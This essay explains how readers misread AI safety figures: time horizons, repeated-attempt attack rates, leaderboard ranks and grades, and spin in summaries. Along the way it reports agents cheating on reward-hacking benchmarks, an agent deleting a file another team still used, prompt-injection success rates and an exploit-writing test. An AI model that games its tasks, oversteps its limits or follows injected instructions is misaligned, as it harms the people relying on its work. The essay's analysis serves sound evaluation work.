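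METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model fails half the time. Readers can easily mistake it for how long a model can work alone, but models that succeed usually finish much faster than a person would. A clarification by one of the study's main authors, which METR published nine months after the original study, puts this misreading first on a long list.

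A regulator who mistakes an agent's four-hour time horizon for its running time might require a human to check its work every four hours. If the agent takes 15 minutes on a task that would take a person four hours, it will attempt 16 such tasks between checks and fail at roughly half.

An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to a METR author, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The curve shows roughly how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The table assumes that s is 1, a round number chosen for illustration.

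| Required chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 90% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last row was calculated rather than measured. METR's author warns that fitting a 99% horizon would require a much larger and better set of tasks.

The type of task matters even more. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such work would be three to seven minutes. A benefits office that wants an agent to click through an old claims system should plan around a horizon of minutes rather than the headline figure.

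Many people have read more into the chart than this. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite it as proof that human-level AI is close, worriers who see it as evidence of a coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures neither jobs lost nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. A February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review called it AI's "most misunderstood graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the article, in which Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff said people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

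Most of these examples concern sweeping forecasts. A narrower mistake is to read the time horizon as the time a model spends working alone. The evidence for this comes mainly from METR's author, who often sees misinterpretations but doesn't count them. That is still good evidence that the mistake happens, since few people hear from more readers of the chart.

METR's own wording may contribute to the misreading. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's summary describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", although agents fail half the tasks at that length. He also questions whose completion times the chart uses. On a set of problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained the software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. A task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore take an expert between 17 minutes and an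 hour, and a company normally gives a job to someone who knows the system.

The chart is decent evidence that models have improved quickly at this kind of work, though it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do in a particular office. Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything meaningful from it. METR's author concedes that the horizon of any one model is imprecise but defends the trend, a doubling every six or seven months over several years. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even fairly large errors in the human times would not change the doubling time much. Witkin reasonably replies that the errors may be worse for long tasks than for short ones, which would make progress look faster than it was. The author admits that most of the longer tasks have estimated times because no human has been timed on them.

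A caption could prevent the most common mistake: "Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. It usually worked much faster than a person."

### A 1% chance per attempt

A 1% attack success rate looks reassuring if the reader imagines a single attack. Attackers can try again, often at little cost. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, it has a chance 1 − p of failing. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

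1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Multiplying a 1% success rate per attempt by 100 attempts does not make success certain, because some sets of 100 attempts will contain two or three successes and others none.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can change the answer greatly. All three cases below have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

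| Where the 1% comes from | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has its own 1% chance | 63% |
| One chatbot in 100 always gives in, and the others never do | 1% for a randomly chosen chatbot |
| One trick in 100 always works, and the attacker tries each once | 100% |

In the second case, repeating a failed attack doesn't help, because the chatbot lacks the weakness, as most chatbots do. In the third, each failure helps the attacker because it rules out one trick. A person who reads the model's refusals and adjusts the next request is more like the attacker in the third case than the one in the first.

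Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 don't fit the assumption that attack attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable. With the injection probes on, 2.05% of the trained attacker's attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts in each of the 40 coding scenarios, that assumption implies at least one success in about 39 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18. Without the probes, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, which implies at least one success in all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 31.

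The formula overstated the risk because the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. With the probes on, no attempt succeeded in 22 scenarios, so the other 18 must have had an average success rate of about 4.6%, more than double the published rate. A firm's risk would be lower than the headline rate suggests if its product resembled one of the 22, and higher if it resembled one of the 18. When a developer publishes results for 15 or 200 attempts, as Anthropic does, readers don't have to assume that the attempts are independent.

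A low failure rate can still produce many failures when a system is heavily used. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, whether or not the failures are independent. If a benefits office's chatbot reveals someone else's details in 0.1% of its 20,000 monthly conversations, the office should expect about 20 breaches a month, or 240 a year. A consumer service with 100 million conversations a day should expect about 100 failures a day even if the rate is one in a million. Clustering affects when failures happen, so the office might see a few each week, or none until a faulty update causes hundreds in one afternoon.

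The opposite mistake is to read "240 breaches a year" without knowing that the chatbot had 240,000 conversations. Neither the count nor the rate shows whether 240 breaches are tolerable, which depends on how much harm each one does and how often human staff commit the same kind of breach.

Very low failure rates are also hard to measure. A METR author estimates that measuring success at the 99% level would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, because a smaller or more uniform set could miss the kind of task a model fails. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, since even a perfect model would score 98% if 2% of them were broken.

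A result of 0% should be reported with the number of runs. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure. A tester would then report 0%, but at 20,000 uses a month the model would misbehave about 200 times.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether readers of safety reports confuse the risk of one attempt with the risk of many, so there is less evidence for this misreading than for misreadings of hallucination rates and time horizons. Preventing it would take a developer very little work. Next to the 2.05% figure, Anthropic could write: "The attacker succeeded in about 1 of every 50 attempts. Given 200 attempts, it succeeded at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios." A deployer can add the number of failures to expect each month at its own volume of use, which no developer can provide for it.

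## Ranks, grades and uncertainty

A figure like a 59% hallucination rate is easy to misread, but it at least shows how often something happened in a test. Many readers see only that a model came second of 20, that its developer earned a C+, or that its risk is "medium". The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft would add safety to the rankings in its model catalogue, where cloud customers choose models. A rank matters a great deal there because customers may look at nothing else.

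### First and second place

Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful prompts to each of two models. One answers 10 of them (2%) and the other answers 15 (3%), so a leaderboard ranks them first and second.

The gap is 1 percentage point, but the tester could have written a different 500 prompts and got somewhat different counts. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. For two separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

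√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n is the number of prompts for each model. Here it comes to 0.99 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap gives a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 2.9 points. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This one includes zero, so the models may be equally safe, or the second may even be slightly safer. Two models that both failed on exactly 2.5% of all possible prompts would still finish five or more failures apart about 36% of the time.

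If the buyer knows nothing else about the two models, the ranking still gives odds of about five to one that the first is safer. The first model is therefore the sensible choice if both cost the same, but the ranking is a poor reason to pay much more for it.

A much larger test would help. If the true rates were 2% and 3%, the tester would need about 3,800 prompts per model for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Even without a larger test, the tester can narrow the interval by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. If both models failed on the same eight prompts, the interval would shrink to between −0.2 and 2.2 points. Testers often have the results for each prompt, but a table of ranks leaves them out.

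When a table ranks more models, chance tends to produce a wider gap between the best and worst scores. If 20 models all had a true failure rate of 2.5% and each were tested on 500 prompts, the lowest failure count would typically be about 6 and the highest about 19. The leaderboard would show rates of 1.2% and 3.8%, a threefold difference between models with the same true rate.

Zero failures in 500 prompts doesn't rule out a true failure rate near 0.6%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. For any test with no failures, the equivalent rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

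Researchers have complained for years that AI benchmarks fail to separate signal from noise. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks and described this fault among others. They work for the European Commission and wrote partly for policymakers, since the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions.

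### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results, at the start of December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, mostly as reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

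| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker's front page gives single percentages, but Faisal also reports a confidence interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Neon's 8.0% is just outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the two models may be equally prone to cheating. Even without intervals, a buyer can trust the order of models far apart in the table, such as Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not the order of neighbours.

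The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent cheats on. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That scenario matters much more than the average score to a company that wants an agent to tidy its servers. Gray Swan publishes results for each type of environment, so the company can look for the one closest to its own.

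The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for reward hacking. Calling any of them "the safest model" would mean ignoring one of the two tests.

Confidence intervals usually cover only sampling error. Software that detects cheating will miss some of it, and more runs won't fix that. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes its cheating rates as lower-bound estimates for this reason. The US standards agency NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Missed cases can also change a ranking. If two agents both cheat 5% of the time, and the software catches 90% of one's cheating but 60% of the other's, the published rates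 will be 4.5% and 3%, and the agent whose cheating is harder to detect will rank better.

A very large test can still leave a model's score uncertain. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to make them misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for a typical model would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. But only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all, so a model's score depends partly on which of them chose to attack it and how hard they tried.

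### Changing the weights

A composite score combines several results into one number, usually by giving each a weight and adding them up. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and changing them can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 95 | 80 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 70 | 85 |
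| Protecting private records | 75 | 85 |
| Composite with equal weights | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Composite with 60% on refusals and 20% on each of the others | 86.0 | 82.0 |

If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, Model D ranks first until refusals count for about 45% of the total, and Model C ranks first above that. Either weighting can be reasonable. A public chatbot for teenagers might justify weighting refusals above 45%, while the benefits office would have good reason to give them less weight because it handles private records and reads documents that claimants upload.

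The same reversal can happen with published grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies in six areas and averages the six scores into an overall grade. Meta came fourth with 1.32 out of 4.3, ahead of the Chinese developer Z.ai with 0.88. In "current harms", which includes scores on safety benchmarks, Z.ai received a C− and Meta a D−. If current harms counted for half of the total and the other five areas shared the rest equally, Z.ai would score slightly higher than Meta.

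Averages also let a strength make up for a weakness. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, which combined a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its plans to control much more powerful AI. Someone worried mainly about losing control of such systems would learn more from the D+. A buyer can avoid this problem by setting a minimum score for each area before looking at any total. If the benefits office required at least 80 for protecting private records, it would reject Model C however it weighted the areas.

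Buyers face another difficulty because the index grades companies, partly on matters such as whistleblowing policies and lobbying. Like a supplier's security certificates, these are evidence about the company, not the model. Enterprise DNA, a business site, recommends the index to leaders deciding which suppliers to trust with their operations and customer data. The index is a reasonable check on the supplier, but it can't replace a test of the model.

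### Where one grade ends and the next begins

OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, a C. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade. Anthropic also received a C+ in December 2025, although its score of 2.67 was 0.36 higher than OpenAI's.

The 2026 report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in the table of results but a C+ in the paragraph above it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. The article gave no sign that the gap between their scores was nine times as large as the change that had lowered OpenAI's grade.

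A difference of 0.03 is also too small to show that OpenAI became less careful. Between the two editions, the panel of experts shrank from eight people to seven, and the institute added two measures, on safety incidents and military use. The experts also decide how much each measure should count within an area. If all seven had graded every area, and one of them had given OpenAI a grade one full letter higher in a single area, its score would have risen by 1/42, or 0.024, which would have been enough to restore the C+. Not every expert graded every area, so individual opinions count for even more. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

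The standards group MLCommons grades models instead of companies. Its AILuminate grades, explained in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, compare a model's share of unacceptable responses with that of a reference system built from two small open models. The right-hand column below uses a hypothetical share of 2% for the reference system.

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable responses in this example |
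|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Models with failure rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be "Good", although one fails more than twice as often. A third model with a rate of 3.1% would be "Fair", although its rate is almost the same as the second model's. If MLCommons adopted a better reference system with a rate of 1%, a model that stayed at 2% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". This is defensible because buyers should expect more as the technology improves, but it means that "Good" describes how a model compares with its competitors, not whether its level of risk is acceptable.

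MLCommons warns of considerable variance in the results, and says that a good grade shows only that the test found no critical weakness. It requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the system, language, benchmark version and the date they looked it up. A buyer who sees "Very Good" in a sales brochure without these details should ask for them. MLCommons also grades each type of hazard separately, so the benefits office could check the grades for privacy and for specialised advice, which covers legal and financial questions.

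Threshold labels have the same boundary problem, and they often sound more like verdicts. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, in which OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability as "Medium". OpenAI had tested text and voice separately and found that voice was low risk and text only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. OpenAI disclosed this, but Samadi suggests readers are more likely to pass on the category than the qualification.

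That worry about readers is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of them. OpenAI also had a reasonable case for the higher label. A developer has to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, and when the evidence is near the threshold, it is usually safer to assume the model has crossed it. The label is then a good guide to the developer's decision but a poor one to how persuasive the model is. It can also describe the model before its developer adds safeguards, so "high capability" does not necessarily mean that the finished product is high-risk.

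### How people read tables and charts

No published experiment seems to have compared how officials or buyers respond to ranks, grades and intervals in AI safety reports. Health managers have faced a similar problem for decades, because governments publish league tables in which some hospital always ranks last.

An alternative to the league table is the control chart, which plots each hospital's result against the average and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. In *A randomized controlled trial of league tables and control charts as aids to health service decision-making* (2004), Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse randomly assigned decision makers to see the same performance data as either a league table or a control chart. People who saw control charts were less inclined to call for investigations into differences that chance could explain.

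A control chart of the 20 identical models would be centred on 12.5 failures, with the usual limits of three standard errors at about 2 and 23. The models with 10 and 15 failures would both be well within those limits, so the difference between them would need no explanation.

But needlessly investigating a hospital or a model often does less harm than missing a dangerous one. A model with a true failure rate of 4%, far above the average of 2.5%, would stay inside those limits about 70% of the time. For severe harms, a tester should use narrower limits and accept more false alarms. The decisions in the trial were also hypothetical, and a manager with a real budget for investigations might have been more selective with either format.

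Even specialists misread error bars, the obvious way to show uncertainty on a chart. Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two averages on a screen until they were just far enough apart to be statistically significant (*Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, 2005). Many of the 473 who responded had serious misconceptions about what the bars meant.

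Two results may differ even if their error bars overlap, and assuming otherwise is a common mistake. If one model fails 10 of 500 prompts and another fails 24, their 95% intervals run from 0.8% to 3.2% and from 2.9% to 6.7%, so they overlap. But the interval for the gap between the two rates runs from 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. It excludes zero, which is good evidence of a real difference. A report that compares two models should therefore print the interval for the gap, so that readers don't have to judge it from the bars.

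Bar charts also distort how readers judge uncertainty. In *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages Are Perceptually Misinterpreted* (2012), Newman and Scholl found that people think a value inside a bar is more likely than one the same distance beyond its end. A buyer who sees a bar ending at a 2% failure rate may therefore think 1% more likely than 3%, and underestimate the risk. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (2014), Correll and Gleicher reported that this bias was smaller with charts that fade out gradually or are wider where values are more likely.

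Dot plots have some of the best results. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they timed their walk to a bus stop. Some saw only a predicted arrival time. Others saw 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, so they could count in how many of the 50 cases the bus would come before they reached the stop. People with the dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the prediction (95% interval: 2 to 8 points).

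This is solid evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions as well as understanding, but people who weren't shown the dots also did well. Participants made the same simple decision repeatedly, whereas a procurement officer rarely chooses a model and may never learn whether the choice was good.

Error bars can also mislead because a precise average may conceal very different individual results. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman showed some participants an interval for the average effect of a treatment and others the much wider range of individual outcomes. Those who saw the interval for the average overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. *An Illusion of Predictability in Scientific Results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports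 the same kind of error among doctors, data scientists and academics, who got a more accurate picture when shown both kinds of range.

For a cheating rate, that would mean printing the interval for the average next to the results for all 25 scenarios. Otherwise, more runs could make a buyer more confident about an average that doesn't describe any of the buyer's tasks.

### Good news and wide margins

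Vivalt and Coville ran some of the few experiments with actual policymakers. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), they recruited people at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, including policymakers, staff who run programmes, and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw evidence about it, and estimated the effect again.

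They made two kinds of mistake, which Vivalt and Coville call asymmetric optimism and variance neglect. In the first, they changed their estimates more in response to evidence that was better than they had expected than to evidence that was worse. In the second, they gave too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals.

A calculation shows what variance neglect could do to someone reading a safety report. Suppose an official expects a model to fail 4% of the time, give or take a standard deviation of 1 point, and then sees a test with a 2% failure rate. The weight the official should give the test is roughly

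V₁ / (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the official's expectation and V₂ is the variance of the test result (in each case, the standard deviation or standard error squared).

| Test result | Weight on the test | Sensible new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 500 prompts | 72% | 2.6% |
| 1 failure in 50 prompts | 20% | 3.6% |

If a test with 50 prompts and a much larger test both find a 2% failure rate, the smaller one should barely change an official's estimate of the model's failure rate. An official who ignored variance would reach the same estimate after either test. Readers of a leaderboard that shows only percentages or ranks have to ignore variance, because they can't see how many prompts each test used.

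If asymmetric optimism also carries over, an official who has already promised residents a chatbot may believe a good score more readily than a bad one. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned the benefits of development programmes and people may react differently to evidence about harm. Variance neglect is the more worrying finding for anyone designing a safety report, because participants saw the intervals and still underused them. Printing an interval in small type under a large rank is unlikely to make readers take enough account of it.

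### The case for ranks and grades

Ranks and grades are popular for good reasons. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, wants to give people "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports. A legislator's aide with ten minutes can learn from the safety index that no company did better than a C+, but may learn nothing from nine system cards. Grades can also combine evidence that has no common unit, such as test results and whistleblowing policies. And when the gaps are as large as the one between the top and bottom of Gray Swan's table, a rank omits little that would change a decision.

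The experiments show that people do better when a short display includes uncertainty in a form they can use. They don't show that people would decide better with a longer report. Fifty dots or a control chart takes up about as much space as a league table.

The other argument for grades is that they push developers to improve. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The last three editions of its *AI Safety Index*, starting with July 2025, offer a rough test of whether this works.

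| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of these seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose, then fell most of the way back. Meta's score has risen steadily, while xAI's has fallen by about half. Over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, the four top companies weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

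This doesn't show that grades don't work, because the panel and the measures changed between editions, and the companies might have done worse without grades. There are small signs that companies are responding to the grades. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, earned praise in December 2025 for answering the institute's survey. But answering the survey also counts towards the grade, so a company can raise its score slightly just by answering it.

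Hospitals provide better evidence for reputational pressure. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals in Wisconsin whose results were published with others that received their results privately. Publication seemed to prompt more work on improvement, particularly in areas where a hospital had scored badly. The effect may be weaker for AI developers, because hospitals compete for local patients and a developer may lose few customers after receiving a C grade.

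The pressure probably comes from making results public and comparable, which doesn't require a separate place for every model. A leaderboard could list the models with 10 and 15 failures as joint first and print both counts. However, ties can't always be assigned consistently. With 500 prompts each, a model with 17 failures is statistically indistinguishable from one with 10 and from one with 24, but the models with 10 and 24 are distinguishable from each other. A leaderboard can instead give each model a range of possible places, such as "1st to 2nd" for the model with 10 failures and "1st to 3rd" for the one with 17.

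## Summaries by journalists, analysts and AI

People who never open a safety report may still learn of its findings from a news article, an expert's commentary or a chatbot. All of these are shorter than the report, so they leave out some details. If they omit a condition of the test, even a careful reader cannot take it into account.

### A browser test and its retellings

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a hacking test on the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in version 147, which the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and asked it to turn them into exploits, working attacks that run the attacker's own code. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five per category.

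Two details in the card limit what the result means. The model attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, without the sandbox that normally stops a hijacked page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. It could exploit four different bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

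On 7 April, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had produced working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The technology news site eWeek shortened this to one line in a list of the model's feats. It wrote in *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* that Mythos scored "90x better" than Anthropic's previous best model at writing Firefox exploits.

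| Condition of the test | System card | Main text of Carlini and colleagues | eWeek's one-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla had already fixed the bugs | stated | stated | missing |
| The model started from known crashes | stated | implied | missing |
| Mythos Preview had 250 trials | stated | missing | missing |
| The browser's sandbox was absent | stated | hinted at | missing |
| Two bugs account for nearly all successes | stated | missing | missing |

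Carlini and colleagues used the phrase "JavaScript shell exploits" in writing for security specialists, who would know that a JavaScript shell is not a whole browser, but a journalist might not realize this.

"90x" is 181 divided by two, but the models had different numbers of attempts, so the figure is not a ratio of success rates. If Opus 4.6 had 300 attempts, Mythos Preview's success rate was over 100 times as high. By the number of bugs each could exploit, the ratio is four to one. A legislator can't tell from any of these figures whether Mythos Preview can break into an up-to-date Firefox, because the bugs no longer exist there.

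The news aggregator Feedbagel made a worse error in its headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*. The percentage is correct, since 181 is 72.4% of 250, but the test had no sandbox to break. The mistake is understandable because Carlini and colleagues also described a separate exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox. The headline applies the easier task's success rate to the harder one. Mythos Preview can still be dangerous to browsers, but the evidence for that is the separate exploit, not the 72.4%.

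A summary can include the test's conditions in only a few more sentences. *Firefox 147*, a set of independent notes on the test, explains that the model received known crashes, that Mozilla had since fixed the flaws, and that the model worked in a container with the JavaScript engine. As with the blackmail test, though, people can repeat the number more easily than the conditions.

### Favourable wording

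Medical researchers have studied many such chains. They call a presentation "spin" if it makes a treatment look better than the results show, whether or not the writer intended it. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traces 41 trials from the abstract (the summary at the top of the article) to the press release and the news. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and the press release and the news repeated it in 16 of those cases. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three had press releases that added some.

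Most of the spin in the news therefore began with the researchers. If the same is true of AI, developers could prevent more misreadings by improving their own summaries than journalists could by checking them. The Firefox test is a counterexample, because the card described the test conditions carefully and later summaries left them out.

A card's own summary can also be wrong. When Anthropic released the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the executive summary listed the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the full assessment listed it as "very low". The error overstated the risk, so it was probably accidental. Until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating.

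*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested whether spin changes readers' conclusions. The researchers rewrote 30 published news stories about drugs to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 900 members of an online patient community to read either the original or the rewritten version of one story. Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

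| Research described in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The effect is large and appears in all three trials, but some of it may come from added information rather than wording, because Boutron and colleagues also added cautions to the versions without spin. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way win approval for use in patients. The researchers had also looked for stories with a lot of spin, so the effect of a typical story is probably smaller.

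Removing the spin made readers less optimistic, but probably not realistic. Those who read the animal and laboratory stories without spin still gave an average rating of 5.8, which seems too high for a success rate below 1%.

Spin seems to sway specialists less. The review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reports that, in an earlier trial by Boutron and others, cancer researchers rated a treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They were also more interested in reading the full article. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because the researchers had more experience and because abstracts give more detail than news stories, such as the size of the study.

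These trials tested only wording that made a treatment look good. News about AI can also be too alarming, and developers can use a hacking score to promote a model as well as to warn about it. Another experiment would be needed to find out whether an alarming summary influences officials as much as a reassuring one.

### Summaries written by AI

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether AI models keep the limits of a finding when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly summaries of abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes: from a statement about the people studied to one about people in general, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

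One article reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" in its summary, leaving out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Summarizing the Firefox result in the same way would produce "Mythos Preview can hack Firefox".

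Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies often made their summaries worse. The odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | The same, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
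| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A user could instead ask for a summary that includes particular conditions, such as the model version, the safeguards and the number of attempts. That seems more promising because it specifies which details to keep, though they did not test it either.

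They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% interval: 3.06 to 7.70), while the human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and not the Claude models, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, so the result doesn't show that AI summaries are worse than newspaper articles.

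Peters and Chin-Yee write that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions than the human ones, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. For example, the odds ratio for Llama 3.3 against the original abstracts is 39. With the simple request, 89% of its summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

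A broad conclusion can still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "was associated" to "is associated" as overgeneralization, but they did not judge whether the evidence justified the change.

The percentages come from tests that ended in March 2025, so they may not hold for current models. Newer models did worse than older ones in most of the comparisons, but AI has improved a great deal since. The closest thing to a 2026 test comes from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026) reports that the service tried using AI to summarize bills, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards. The service had tried six models, according to the House Administration Committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

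The service's staff write these summaries professionally, so they are well placed to judge them. But the 3% figure doesn't measure accuracy alone. A summary could fail an official standard because it misstates a provision, leaves one out or is in the wrong style, and an aide preparing for a meeting would mind only the first two. The service also had an interest in the outcome, since it was asking for $1.6 million, partly for a specialized model, and told members it would prefer them to bring their questions to its staff.

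### Chatbots in Congress

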